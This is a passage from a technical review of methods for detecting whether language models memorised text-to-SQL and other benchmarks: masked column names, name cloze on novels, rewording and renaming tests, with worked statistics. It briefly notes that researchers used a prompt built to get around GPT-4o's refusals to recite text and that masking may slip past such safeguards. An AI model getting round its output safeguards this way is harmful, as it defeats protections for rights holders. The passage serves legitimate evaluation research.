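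The synthetic control does not show whether the method can distinguish memory from a sensible inference about incomes or flowers, because its columns have no connection with any real subject and common sense cannot help a model guess them. The models' failure on the control shows only that the questions do not leak their answers.

### What carries over to column names

Most of Silvestri and colleagues' controls have an equivalent in a masked-name test:

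| When values are hidden | When column names are hidden |
|---|---|
| Questions about rare rows | Masks on names that outsiders miss |
| A guesser that picks common values | A guesser that picks common names for this type of column |
| Real and altered versions of each table | The original schema and a copy with different names |
| A synthetic dataset | New schemas on real subjects |
| McNemar's test against a guesser | The same test, if it allows for names from one database |

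Renaming every column to `f1` and `f2` does not carry over, because it removes the very thing the model has to restore.

A tester could also use the five-option format, in which random guessing succeeds exactly 20 percent of the time. It may detect knowledge too weak for a model to write out the name unaided. The wrong options must be as natural as the right one, such as `phone`, `tel`, `mobile` and `contact_no` beside the original `phone_number`. A model may still pick the original because it generally favors that name, so its score needs to be compared with that of a guesser that has not seen the schema.

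### Finding names that outsiders miss

The most direct way to find out which names can be guessed is to ask people who know SQL but have never used the benchmark. Each person sees the masked schema and writes several guesses for every blank, say five, because a name missed on the first try may still be fairly easy. If anyone produces the original name, the tester marks it as predictable. But people have read far fewer schemas than a language model has, so some names that they all miss will be easy for the model.

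A model that finished training before the benchmark existed is a closer match for the tested model's guessing ability. In the Spaceship Titanic comparison, the GPT-4 versions whose training data ended in 2021 served as this control. It works best for recent benchmarks, since last year's model may be nearly as good a guesser as this year's. It is less suited to Spider, which dates from 2018, when no language model could do the task well. The control model must also predate the schemas, not just the benchmark that collected them.

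As an easy first filter, a tester can count how often each column name occurs in a large collection of other public schemas and keep the rarest names. Silvestri and colleagues do something similar with rows, scoring them by how rare their combinations of values are and drawing questions from the rarest. This filter is not enough by itself because a rare name can still be easy to guess from nearby columns, as `template_type_code` is beside `template_type_description`.

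The tester should not choose which names to mask by having the model under test attempt the masked schema. Discarding every name the model got right would remove the names it remembered along with those it guessed. A safer way to find the names it produces out of habit is to follow Lee and colleagues and give it only a short description of the column, without the schema or the name of the database. If the original name appears among 32 samples, the tester drops that name from the test. This may discard a few names that the model remembers, which makes the test more conservative.

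The tester has to apply the same filter to both sets of databases and finalize the list of names before running the test. The filter leaves fewer names. In `network_1`, perhaps only `liked_id` would remain, and some small databases would drop out.

### Copies with different names

Another control doesn't need a separate set of databases. For each benchmark schema, someone writes a copy with the same tables, data types and keys but different column names. For example, `Edispl` might become `EngCap` and `pet_age` become `years_old`. The script hides the same columns in both versions.

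A model that remembers the benchmark should do better on the original schema than on the renamed copy, while one that is guessing should do about equally well on both. A model that remembers may even write `Edispl` where the copy has `EngCap`, which would be especially strong evidence of recall because nothing in the copy suggests that spelling. The subject, number of columns and language are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference in performance.

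Choosing the new names is difficult. The original designer probably took the most natural name, so the copy gets a less natural one that is harder to guess. A model that has never seen the benchmark will then do better on the original and appear to remember it. Asking a language model for the new names can cause the opposite error, because it will supply names that models favour, and the annotators in the study by Lee and colleagues preferred such names to the originals. The independent guessers should therefore attempt both versions, and the tester should keep only the pairs of names that the guessers find equally hard.

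### Subtracting what a guesser can do

In a hypothetical example, a tester hides 100 column names in a public benchmark and 100 in a comparison set that the model cannot have seen. A guesser that predates both sets also tries to predict all 200 names.

| | Benchmark | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Names restored by the model | 48 | 30 |
| Names restored by the guesser | 30 | 20 |
| **Model's lead over the guesser** | **18** | **10** |
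| Restored by the model only | 21 | 12 |
| Restored by the guesser only | 3 | 2 |

The raw gap between the two sets is 48 − 30 = 18 points. But the guesser also did 10 points better on the benchmark, so the benchmark's names are easier. Subtracting the guesser's score from the model's on each set leaves leads of 18 and 10 points, and the adjusted gap is

$$(48 - 30) - (30 - 20) = 8 \text{ points}.$$

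More than half of the raw gap came from easier names.

The model has never seen the comparison set, so its 10-point lead there must come from guessing better than the baseline model. A tester who looked only at the benchmark would have attributed the whole 18-point lead to contamination. McNemar's test would not have prevented this mistake, because it flags both sets at a threshold of 0.01. It gives $p \approx 0.0001$ on the benchmark (21 names against 3) and $p \approx 0.006$ on the comparison set (12 against 2).

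The names that the guesser missed give a sharper comparison. There are 70 of them in the benchmark, of which the model restored 21, or 30 percent. In the comparison set it restored 12 out of 80, or 15 percent. If the model guesses equally well on these hard names in both sets, the share it remembers follows from the earlier formula:

$$k = \frac{0.30 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 0.18.$$

The model appears to remember about 18 percent of the benchmark's hard names. As with any pooled average, the tester should find the margin of error by resampling whole databases, not single names. Reading the 21 answers also helps, because a set that includes several names like `Edispl` is much better evidence of recall than 21 names like `start_date` that the guesser happened to miss.

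## How well masked-name tests separate seen from unseen data

Measuring how often a contamination test is wrong requires material already known to be in or absent from the model's training data. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for masked column names. The nearest evidence comes from tests that mask other things, such as a character's name in a novel or an unusual word in an exam question.

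### Error rates and the ROC curve

Suppose a tester knows that a model trained on four databases and never saw four others. The model correctly predicts 80, 60, 30 and 0 percent of the hidden column names in the seen databases, and 50, 20, 10 and 0 percent in the unseen ones. The tester must choose a threshold and classify databases that score above it as seen. The true positive rate is the share of seen databases that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of unseen databases that do.

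| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 5% | 75% | 75% |

A ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUC, is the probability that a random seen database scores higher than a random unseen one, counting a tie as half. Here the seen database scores higher in 11 of the 16 possible pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 11.5/16, or 0.72. A test no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

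The Mann–Whitney test compares GPT-3.5's score on each of the 19 Spider databases with its score on each of the ten in Termite. The Spider database scored higher in 133.5 of the 190 pairs, counting ties as half, which gives an AUC of 0.70. A threshold of 45 percent would flag seven of the Spider databases and none of those in Termite. These figures measure how well the score separates Spider from Termite. They would also measure how well it detects contamination if GPT-3.5 had seen all 19 Spider databases and the names in both sets were equally easy to guess, but neither is certain.

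### Hidden character names

Ranaldi and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues' name cloze test for novels as one of their inspirations. The test hides the only name in a short passage and asks a model to supply it. Chang and colleagues ran it on 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Always answering "Mary" would have been right 0.6 percent of the time.

GPT-4 restored 98 percent of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 percent in the first Harry Potter book. GPT-3.5 restored 82 and 43 percent. Most books scored far lower, as the averages for four of the groups show:

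| Books | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classics from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |

GPT-4 did better on books with more copies on the web. The correlation between its accuracy and the number of Google results for short extracts was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books.

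OpenAI has not disclosed what these models trained on, but Chang and colleagues could check one result for BERT. It scored close to zero on nearly every book but restored 13 percent of the names in *Fifty Shades of Grey*. BERT's training data included BookCorpus, which its creators described as a collection of free books by unpublished authors. Chang and colleagues searched a public copy of BookCorpus and found the novel in it.

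A character's name is much harder to infer than a column name, because a novelist can call a character almost anything and the passage contains no other names to narrow the choice. A column name has to fit the column's contents and the neighbouring columns. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 13 percent of the hidden column names in Termite, over 20 times the success rate of answering "Mary" for every hidden character name. A few correct character names are therefore strong evidence that a model has seen a book, but the same number of correct column names may come from guessing.

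When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got a name wrong, they were almost four times as likely to give one typical of the books they knew best as one typical of the books they knew least. A model could similarly fill the blanks in an unseen schema with names from a schema it has memorised. Some of these would match by accident, which would be another source of false positives.

### Translated and shuffled passages

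In *OWL*, Srivastava and colleagues repeated name cloze with passages from 20 novels in ten languages: the English originals, published translations into Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and new machine translations into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they found no translations of the books. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, restored 38.6 percent of the names in English, 19.7 percent in the published translations and 6.3 percent in the machine translations. On books published in 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen, the models averaged 1.5 percent.

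The translations did not exist when GPT-4o was trained, so it probably succeeded on them because its training data included the books in other languages. A model could likewise predict masked column names in a schema it was not trained on if someone adapted that schema from a tutorial in the training data.

Shuffling the words of each passage lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in English and by 1.1 points in the new translations. The models still restored some names, so they were recognising books partly by their vocabulary. In English, average accuracy also rose with passage length, from about 9 percent for the shortest passages to 33 percent for the longest. If schemas behave similarly, the test is more likely to miss that a model has seen a small database, because the model has less to recognise.

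### Near-chance results on papers and Wikipedia

Popular novels are an easy case because the web is full of copies of them and quotations from them. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki and colleagues tried name cloze on less familiar text with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 70B.

One dataset had about 100 passages from scientific papers posted in late 2020, which they assumed the models had seen, and about 100 from papers posted between November 2024 and April 2025, after the models' training data ended. The other had passages from about 200 Wikipedia articles, in versions from December 2020 and April 2025. They compared name cloze with three other methods that need only a model's text output:

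| Method | What the model has to do | AUC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Name cloze | Restore a hidden name | 0.48–0.56 |
| DE-COP | Pick the original passage from among three paraphrases | 0.42–0.55 |
| Prefix probing | Continue a passage word for word | 0.50–0.52 |
| Familiarity ranking | Rank an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage | 0.47–0.57 |

All four were close to chance. Name cloze did so badly because of its high false positive rate. GPT-4o restored the hidden name in 61 percent of the older scientific passages, but also in 50 percent of the new ones. Unlike the passages from novels, these could contain other names, which gave the models clues. Tests that mask column names give similar clues, since most of the schema stays visible.

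Janicki and colleagues also hid every name in a scientific passage at once, which is more like masking several columns of a database. GPT-3.5 restored 24.2 percent of the names in the older papers and 22.3 percent in the newer ones. These figures are success rates, so they should not be compared with an AUC of 0.5. All six models did better on the older papers, and Claude had the largest gap, at 45.8 against 36.2 percent. The researchers consider this their strongest evidence of memorisation. But a 2025 paper may mention methods and projects that got their names after a model's training ended, while the names in a 2020 paper may appear in many other sources the model was trained on. So the gap could arise even if the models had seen none of the papers.

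### Why a result near 0.5 may be too pessimistic

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on the older papers. If they had seen only some of them, name cloze would look worse than it is. Let $p$ be the share of the older passages that a model really saw, and suppose that it does no better on the rest than on new ones. Then

$$\text{observed gap} = p \times \text{true gap},$$

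where the gap is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If GPT-4o had seen half of the older passages, its gap of 11 points would correspond to a true gap of 22. On the other hand, with so few passages, a gap of 11 points would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The Wikipedia comparison is even less informative, because both groups come from the same articles. A model that has memorised the 2020 version can often supply the same name in the 2025 version. GPT-4o restored the name in 80.3 percent of passages from both years, as we would expect if it knew the articles well.

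How often a text is repeated in the training data also affects detection. A paragraph from a paper's results section may occur there once or twice, whereas people copy a popular benchmark into many code repositories and tutorials. Results for rare paragraphs may therefore underestimate how well the test works on Spider.

The AUC also depends on how many names the tester combines. Janicki and colleagues judged each passage by a single name, while Chang and colleagues used 100 for each book. If GPT-4o's rates of 61 and 50 percent applied independently to every hidden name, the AUC would be 0.56 with one name, 0.64 with five and about 0.95 with 100. Combining names over a whole benchmark can therefore make a weak signal reliable, provided that the unseen names are equally easy to guess, but the signal remains weak for one database with five or six blanks.

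### Training a model on known material

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues removed the doubt about what the model had seen by contaminating it themselves. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), they took GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions released after GPT-3.5's training data ended, and trained GPT-3.5 further on it. They then hid single words in the questions and compared the model with the original version:

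| Words hidden | Restored by the original | Restored by the contaminated model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that ChatGPT judged informative | 39% | 89% | 50 points |
| Words that BERT considered unlikely | 17% | 90% | 73 points |
| The same, without those a small model could guess | 7% | 85% | 78 points |

The last row supports masking only the column names that outsiders fail to guess. Removing the guessable words cut the original model's score by more than half but lowered the contaminated model's by only five points. However, extra training on one small dataset is much stronger exposure than training on the same text within a large web archive.

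Ravichander and colleagues also compared passages from popular books with passages from books published in 2023. They called a passage memorised if a model restored at least two hidden character names. GPT-4 did so on 75 percent of the passages from popular books, and GPT-3.5 on 47 percent. Popular books accounted for 82 percent of the passages flagged for GPT-4 and 83 percent of those flagged for GPT-3.5. Since the two groups were about the same size, the false positive rates were roughly 16 percent for GPT-4 and 10 percent for GPT-3.5. The method clearly beat chance on this text, which probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

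Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the effect of repetition directly. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and inserted test questions, book passages and biographies into the training data between one and 256 times. They chose at random which texts to insert and which to leave out, so dates and difficulty could not give the answer away. For questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, a simple detector based on token probabilities had these AUCs on the larger model:

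| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

That model trained on 500 billion tokens. With a smaller training set, the same number of copies led to stronger memorization, so these counts do not apply to commercial models, which train on far more text.

The detector in the table had access to probabilities, and a test that uses only text output would probably need more copies. Wei and colleagues found a difference in probabilities for Wikipedia passages after four copies, but a difference in verbatim recall only after 16.

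One experiment resembles masking a column while leaving the rest of the schema visible. Researchers inserted made-up biographies into the training data, each with nine details such as a birthplace and a university. They then hid one detail and had the model choose among candidates by probability. With most of the biography visible, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset was right almost every time after training on 16 copies. It did much worse when given only the person's name.

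*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers insert some test examples into the training data at known rates. A developer could measure the error rates of the column-name test in the same way, by inserting some database schemas, holding back others at random, and masking column names in both groups. Outsiders could do a smaller version by training an open-weight model further on half of a newly written set of schemas.

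### How the test misses contamination

A model can lose what it learned earlier in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted their texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. A model can also retain only some details of a document, so a tester who masks a quarter of the columns may happen to mask the ones it no longer retains.

Tests that require an exact answer can miss some of what a model knows. GPT-4o named the book and author for 92.3 percent of the English passages in *OWL*, but restored only 38.6 percent of the hidden character names. Part of this difference arose because the passages for the first task still contained the character's name. Silvestri and colleagues likewise used multiple-choice questions to detect contamination from the Adult Income dataset in models that could not recite its rows.

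A model may also decline to answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini refused to continue passages word for word and offered summaries instead, so Janicki and colleagues needed a prompt designed to get around the refusals. GPT-3.5 attempted the task without such a prompt.

Developers can train a model not to recite text, or filter its output. Ravichander and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 *New York Times* articles that the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI had presented as memorised by the model. By May 2024, GPT-4 no longer reproduced them. Asking it to continue the articles separated them from newer CNN articles no better than chance. Asking it to guess hidden unusual words worked somewhat better. This test flagged 44 percent of the *Times* articles, and 65 percent of the articles it flagged were from the *Times*. With GPT-3.5, the hidden-word test did little better than chance. Masking may get past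 some safeguards, but a low score can still reflect how a developer trained the model to behave.

Smaller models recover fewer masked words. In the Llama 2 family, the 70-billion-parameter model recovered about seven times as many unusual words from fiction as the 7-billion-parameter one. In *OWL*, accuracy on English names rose from 8.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 33.1 percent for one with 405 billion. A negative result for a small model therefore does not rule out memorization in a larger one trained on the same data.

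A score of zero on one database is weak evidence that the model never saw it. A model that has a 30 percent chance of remembering each column name, and cannot guess the ones it forgets, will miss all five masked names in a schema 17 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 scored zero on 6 of 19 Spider databases and 6 of 10 Termite databases. Even if it had seen all of Spider and none of Termite, and the two sets were equally easy to guess, a zero would only lower the probability that it had seen a given database from 50 percent to about 34 percent.

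### Which models have taken the column-name test

The published results for masked column names cover only GPT-3.5. Ranaldi and colleagues mention small pilot experiments suggesting that contamination also affects GPT-4, but give no figures. No one appears to have published a repeat on a model from 2025 or 2026, and GPT-3.5's scores cannot predict how newer models would do.

Bordt and colleagues came closest to validating a test based on column names when they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list all the columns of ten datasets. Both models succeeded on eight and failed on Spaceship Titanic and the unreleased pneumonia records. This result separates seen from unseen data perfectly, but most of the eight are standard teaching examples, and two unseen datasets are too few to estimate a false positive rate. A test that wrongly flagged half of all unseen datasets would still have a one in four chance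 of flagging neither.

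## Whether knowing the schema inflates the benchmark score

A model that can predict Spider's masked column names won't necessarily score higher on Spider, because a text-to-SQL prompt already lists those names. Contamination inflates the score only if it helps the model in some other way.

### How prior knowledge could help

If a prompt asks "Which people aged 34 or over have Alice in their name?" and shows the model the names `People`, `age` and `name`, remembering those names adds nothing. *DatalogBench* (2026), a benchmark for the query language Datalog, relies on this argument. Its prompts supply a renamed schema, so a model can't pass by reciting familiar text that doesn't fit that schema. *DatalogBench* acknowledges that a model may still recall the structure of a program and adapt it to the new names.

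Prior knowledge is useful when the prompt leaves something out or is unclear:

- **Links between tables.** If the dump lacks foreign keys, the model has to work out which columns to join.
- **Obscure names.** In a BIRD database of Californian schools, `DOC` is a code for the type of school district, and 52 means an elementary school district.
- **Values.** A column of countries may contain "USA", "US" or "United States", and a query with the wrong spelling returns nothing.
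- **The annotators' habits.** A question that asks which countries singers come from may or may not require the query to remove duplicates.
- **The answer.** A model that remembers the reference query can write it out without working anything out.

Remembering the schema helps a model link tables and, to some extent, interpret obscure names. Memory would help with the rest of the task only if the model had seen the rows, questions or reference queries, which the masked-name test doesn't check.

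A model benefits most from knowing or guessing table and column names when the prompt hides them. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that sees business terms for the data and normally learns the real names from a translation tool. Without the tool, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to supply the names itself and still succeeded on 76.8 percent of tasks. When the researchers replaced every name with a code such as `c_06e4c`, its success rate fell to 22.2 percent. The business terms closely resembled the original names, so the model may have guessed them rather than remembered them. Either way, the standard text-to-SQL prompt removes this advantage by showing the names.

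### GPT-3.5's SQL accuracy

Ranaldi and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 a complete database dump, including foreign keys and sample rows, and had it explain the contents. They then sent each question separately, with the dump and that explanation as context.

They scored the answers by test-suite accuracy, the share of queries that return the same results as the reference query on every database in a set. They used up to 1,000 random databases. A program graded 97 percent of the queries, and three people graded the rest, which used functions the SQL server didn't support.

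The difficulty of a question depends on its reference query. Easy queries use a single table. Medium ones contain a join or an aggregation, such as a count or an average, and hard ones contain more of these. Extra-hard queries may also nest one query inside another. These are the average scores per database, in percent:

| Difficulty | Spider | Termite | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.11 | 74.00 | 16.11 |
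| Medium | 77.21 | 67.06 | 10.15 |
| Hard | 48.83 | 28.33 | 20.50 |
| Extra-hard | 30.94 | 31.14 | −0.20 |

Ranaldi and colleagues attribute the gaps to contamination. But there are so few databases that the gaps for easy and hard questions are only slightly more than twice their standard errors, and the gap for medium questions barely exceeds its standard error. Termite's column names were probably in Italian, which could also make the questions harder for GPT-3.5. The human check would not have revealed this if the annotators read Italian.

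If GPT-3.5 had memorised Spider's reference queries, it should have had a large advantage on the extra-hard questions, which are the hardest to answer from scratch, but it showed none. The margin of error on these questions is nearly 20 points either way, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed.

### Removing the links between tables

Ranaldi and colleagues devised adversarial table disconnection (ATD) to get stronger evidence that memory caused the gaps. They removed the foreign keys from each dump but kept the table and column names. They also removed the sample rows, because matching values in two tables can reveal a link. A model that has memorized how the tables fit together should perform better after these removals than one that has never seen the tables, so they expected larger losses on Termite.

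| Difficulty | Change on Spider | Change on Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.97 | −12.00 |
| Medium | −4.50 | −3.36 |
| Hard | −0.12 | −5.66 |
| Extra-hard | −1.98 | −2.16 |

They conclude that memorisation plays a crucial role in GPT-3.5's performance. The details don't support such a firm conclusion.

The largest difference is on easy questions, which use only one table and so need no foreign keys. Losing the sample rows is a more likely cause than losing the foreign keys, because the rows show what a column contains and how its values are spelled. GPT-3.5 may have memorized Spider's rows, or Spider's English columns may have been easier to understand without examples.

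The 12-point drop is also only six questions out of about 50. GPT-3.5 got two fewer questions right in both `galleria` and `centri` and one fewer in both `coronavirus` and `bowling`, while its scores on the other six databases didn't change. If ATD made no real difference, each of those four databases would have been as likely to gain as to lose, and there would have been a one in eight chance of all four moving in the same direction.

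On hard questions, which need several tables, GPT-3.5's score changed in only three Termite databases. It fell by 67 points in `galleria` and 40 in `coronavirus`, but rose by 50 in `recensioni`. These changes are large because each database has only a few hard questions. Ranaldi and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation in the model's answers.

On medium questions, the result contradicts their prediction, since GPT-3.5 lost more accuracy on Spider than on Termite. A third of the Spider loss comes from `flight_2`, where accuracy fell from 77 to 47 percent. GPT-3.5 had restored none of that database's masked names, so the fall could mean that ATD does the most harm where the model has memorized the least. But it is also hard to tell from the names in `flight_2` how two of its tables are linked. The `Airline` column in the flights table holds a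 number that matches `uid` in the airlines table, which is hard to see without sample rows.

A more informative version would remove the keys and the rows in separate runs, use only questions that need a join, and ask each question several times.

### Whether restored names go with correct queries

If knowing a schema helps GPT-3.5 write SQL, it should do better on the Spider databases whose column names it restored. Ranaldi and colleagues list its column-name and SQL scores for each database but don't compare them. The results below come from a new calculation using Appendices C and D of their paper. It covers the 19 databases with both scores and uses medium-difficulty questions because all 19 have them.

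| Database | Masked names restored | Medium questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| `voter_1` | 100% | 100% |
| `network_1` | 100% | 77% |
| `concert_singer` | 78% | 63% |
| `singer` | 0% | 100% |
| `museum_visit` | 0% | 88% |
| `car_1` | 0% | 41% |

Across all 19 databases, the correlation between how well GPT-3.5 restored masked names and how accurately it answered questions is $r = 0.11$, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-3.5 averaged 79.5 percent on medium questions in the six databases where it restored no names, and 76.9 percent in the other 13. For easy questions, the correlation is 0.02. In `voter_1`, GPT-3.5 restored every masked name but got only two-thirds of the easy questions right.

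The sample is too small to rule out a real relationship. The usual way to find a margin of error is to transform the correlation into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.25 for 19 databases. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from −0.37 to 0.53. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a relationship, the true correlation would have to be about 0.6. Single databases also have a large influence. Leaving out `voter_1` changes the correlation to −0.06, and leaving out `car_1` instead changes it to −0.03.

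Both scores are also noisy, which weakens any correlation between them. DC-accuracy often depends on five or six names, and some databases have harder questions. Even a strong correlation would have been ambiguous, because clear, conventional names are easier to guess and also make a database easier to query. The published data therefore provide no evidence that GPT-3.5 did better where it knew the names, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit.

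### Rewording the questions

ATD changes the schema and leaves the questions alone. Safarzadeh and colleagues did the reverse with SPENCE, which tests whether models depend on a benchmark's original wording. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give GPT-5 the schema and reference query for a question, and ask it for ten differently worded questions with the same meaning.
2. Turn the original and each new version into a tree that shows how the words depend on one another grammatically.
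3. Count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one tree into the other. Rank the new versions from 1 (closest to the original) to 10 (most distant).
4. Use a text-embedding model, which represents meaning as numbers, to discard versions that stray too far from the original.
5. Have each model under test answer the original and the remaining versions, and compare its accuracy at each rank with its accuracy on the same questions in their original form.

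For example, "How many singers do we have?" was reworded as "How many singers are recorded in the database?" The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, two open-weight OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B), Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B.

They summarised the trend with Kendall's $\tau$, which is −1 if accuracy falls at every step away from the original and 0 if there is no trend:

| Benchmark | Released | Change at the most distant ranks | Average $\tau$ |
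|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | Losses above 10 to 15 points for every model | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | Large losses, above 10 to 15 points for some models | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | Clear losses, smaller than on Spider | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | Almost none | −0.35 |

Kendall's $\tau$ measures how consistently accuracy falls from rank to rank, not how far. It would also be −1 if accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point at each rank, so the losses in points matter more.

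Safarzadeh and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the decline. The distant versions weren't much longer than the close ones, and accuracy still fell among versions that had about the same number of words in common with the original. In the failures they inspected, the reworded questions still contained the words that point to the right tables and columns. When they repeated the Spider test with rewordings by Llama 4 Maverick, accuracy fell again, but the three models they tested lost only 6 to 8 points at the most distant rank.

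Some rewordings changed the meaning of the question. Annotators compared 300 rewordings with the original questions and judged just over 85 percent equivalent. One Spider question asks for the distinct countries of singers over 20, but its rewording at rank 8 asks how many such countries there are. A model that correctly answers the reworded question gets no credit. The share judged equivalent was about the same at ranks 1, 5 and 10, so these errors don't explain the downward trend, though they may lower accuracy at every rank.

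### Whether the benchmark's age explains the losses

Safarzadeh and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that models have had more exposure to older benchmarks. But SParC and CoSQL reuse Spider's databases, so the comparison is between one older family of benchmarks and BIRD. SParC and CoSQL also consist of conversations, and the researchers reworded only the last question in each conversation. The earlier questions still provided context, which may be why the losses were smaller than on Spider.

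The rewordings may also have made BIRD's questions easier. One original question asks about schools under the "Elementary School District", which the model has to connect with code 52 in the `DOC` column. GPT-5 had seen the reference query, and its versions mention code 52 outright. Such hints could offset any accuracy the models lost because of the unfamiliar wording.

All six models came out after BIRD, so they could have seen it too. Safarzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship with age is only a correlation and that the benchmarks may differ in difficulty and style. A better control would be a set of new databases with new questions in Spider's style. If rewording those questions caused the same losses, the models would simply be sensitive to wording.

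Even if exposure explains the pattern, it would be exposure to Spider's questions, which could inflate a score even if knowing the schema didn't help.

### Changing the appearance of familiar data

A similar experiment on ordinary tables separates knowledge of column names from knowledge of the rows. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty labelled rows from a dataset and asked them to classify others, such as whether a Titanic passenger survived. They presented five memorised datasets and five new ones in several formats. GPT-4's average accuracy on the memorised ones fell as the format changed:

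| Format | What changed | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 89% |
| Perturbed | A few digits, and names or other identifiers | 85% |
| Task | Also column names, category labels, rounding and the mention of the dataset | 83% |

The total drop is 6 points, and half of it comes from the Titanic data, where accuracy fell from 96 to 80 percent. GPT-3.5 lost about 3 points. On the new datasets, neither model's accuracy dropped meaningfully, so the changes themselves didn't make the task much harder. This is good evidence that memorisation inflated the scores on the familiar data.

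But about 4 of GPT-4's 6 points disappeared before anyone changed a column name. The FICO credit records are an even closer parallel to a known schema, because GPT-4 knew their columns but had not memorised the rows. Its accuracy on them stayed at 67 or 68 percent in all three formats, so knowing the column names gave it no visible advantage.

A drop after renaming doesn't always come from contamination. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) had language models correct errors in public tables. In one table of films, 190 entries gave three consecutive years instead of one, and the middle year was right in 88 percent of them. They then replaced the names of films and people with invented ones but left the years unchanged.

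| Films in the table | Years that DeepSeek-V4-Pro corrected |
|---|---|
| Real films from the benchmark | 91% |
| Real films from outside it | 96% |
| Invented names made of English words | 18% |
| Invented names made of random syllables | 13% |

The model did even better on real films from outside the benchmark than on the benchmark itself, so its lower score with invented names does not show that it had memorised the benchmark. Yang and colleagues also asked it to continue the benchmark tables row by row and found no evidence of memorisation. The model may have known the films' release dates, or unfamiliar names may have changed how it chose among the years. A renaming test therefore needs a control with familiar names and new data.

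### What a recent model remembers

The best evidence on a current model comes from *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave the model a benchmark question and the name of the database, but no schema or access to the data. This is a harder version of the masked-name test because Opus had to supply every table and column name to write a working query. The test also shows whether the model remembers the reference queries. One of the benchmarks, Spider-Realistic, consists of Spider questions reworded to mention fewer column names.

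| | Spider-Realistic | KaggleDBQA | BIRD (training part) | BIRD Mini-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 508 | 185 | 348 | 500 |
| Correct result without the schema | 94.7% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 86.2% |
| Same SQL as the reference query | 92.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 58.4% |
| Correct result with the database | 92.7% | 76.2% | 80.2% | Not reported |

Some matches could be accidental, since anyone might guess `SELECT count(*) FROM singer`. But Opus also reproduced each benchmark's conventions, such as its abbreviations for table names. It did about as well without the schema as with it, which is hard to explain without extensive memory of these benchmarks. The BIRD results also show that it isn't safe to assume a 2026 model hasn't seen that benchmark.

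Memon and colleagues tested whether Opus needed this memory. They had another language model rename every table and column in eight BIRD databases without reusing any word of three or more letters from the old name. They also had the questions reworded. Opus answered 72.3 percent of 177 questions correctly with the original names and 72.9 percent with the new ones, a difference of one question. This suggests that familiar names contributed little to its score.

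That result applies to an agent that could run up to eight queries and inspect the data before answering. A model that gets a single attempt can't compensate for lost memory in this way. Opus also received candidate queries from a smaller model, and these differed between the two conditions only in their names. The smaller model was built on one trained on the same BIRD questions, so its candidates may have included remembered answers even in the renamed test. Opus could also still have recalled the structure of a query and filled in the new names.

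Opus scored 97.4 percent on 227 new questions about eight databases built from data published after its training cutoff. Memory of a benchmark can't explain that score, but these questions often name the column or code required, which makes them easier than BIRD's. The gap between this score and the 80 percent on BIRD therefore doesn't measure how much contamination affects scores.

Corrections to a benchmark offer another check, because a model that memorised the old answers would tend to prefer them to the corrected ones. In 2025, BIRD's maintainers revised their reference answers, which changed the expected result for 83 questions in its development set. Opus matched the old result on 39 and the new one on 26, while the smaller model matched the old result on 15 and the new one on 24. With only 83 questions, neither difference is statistically significant.

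### Which tests to run, and in what order

Column masking is a sensible first step because it needs only schemas. The tests that follow need questions and a way to grade SQL, and the later ones take more work.

1. **Ask for SQL without the schema.** Give the model only the question and the database name, for both the benchmark and the comparison set. This is cheap and can reveal memorised reference queries, which threaten the score more directly than a familiar schema does. Count exact matches separately for short, obvious queries and for long ones.
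2. **Rename the schema and measure SQL accuracy again.** Keep the data, the questions and the rest of the prompt the same. Use clear new names, since codes would make the task harder for any model.
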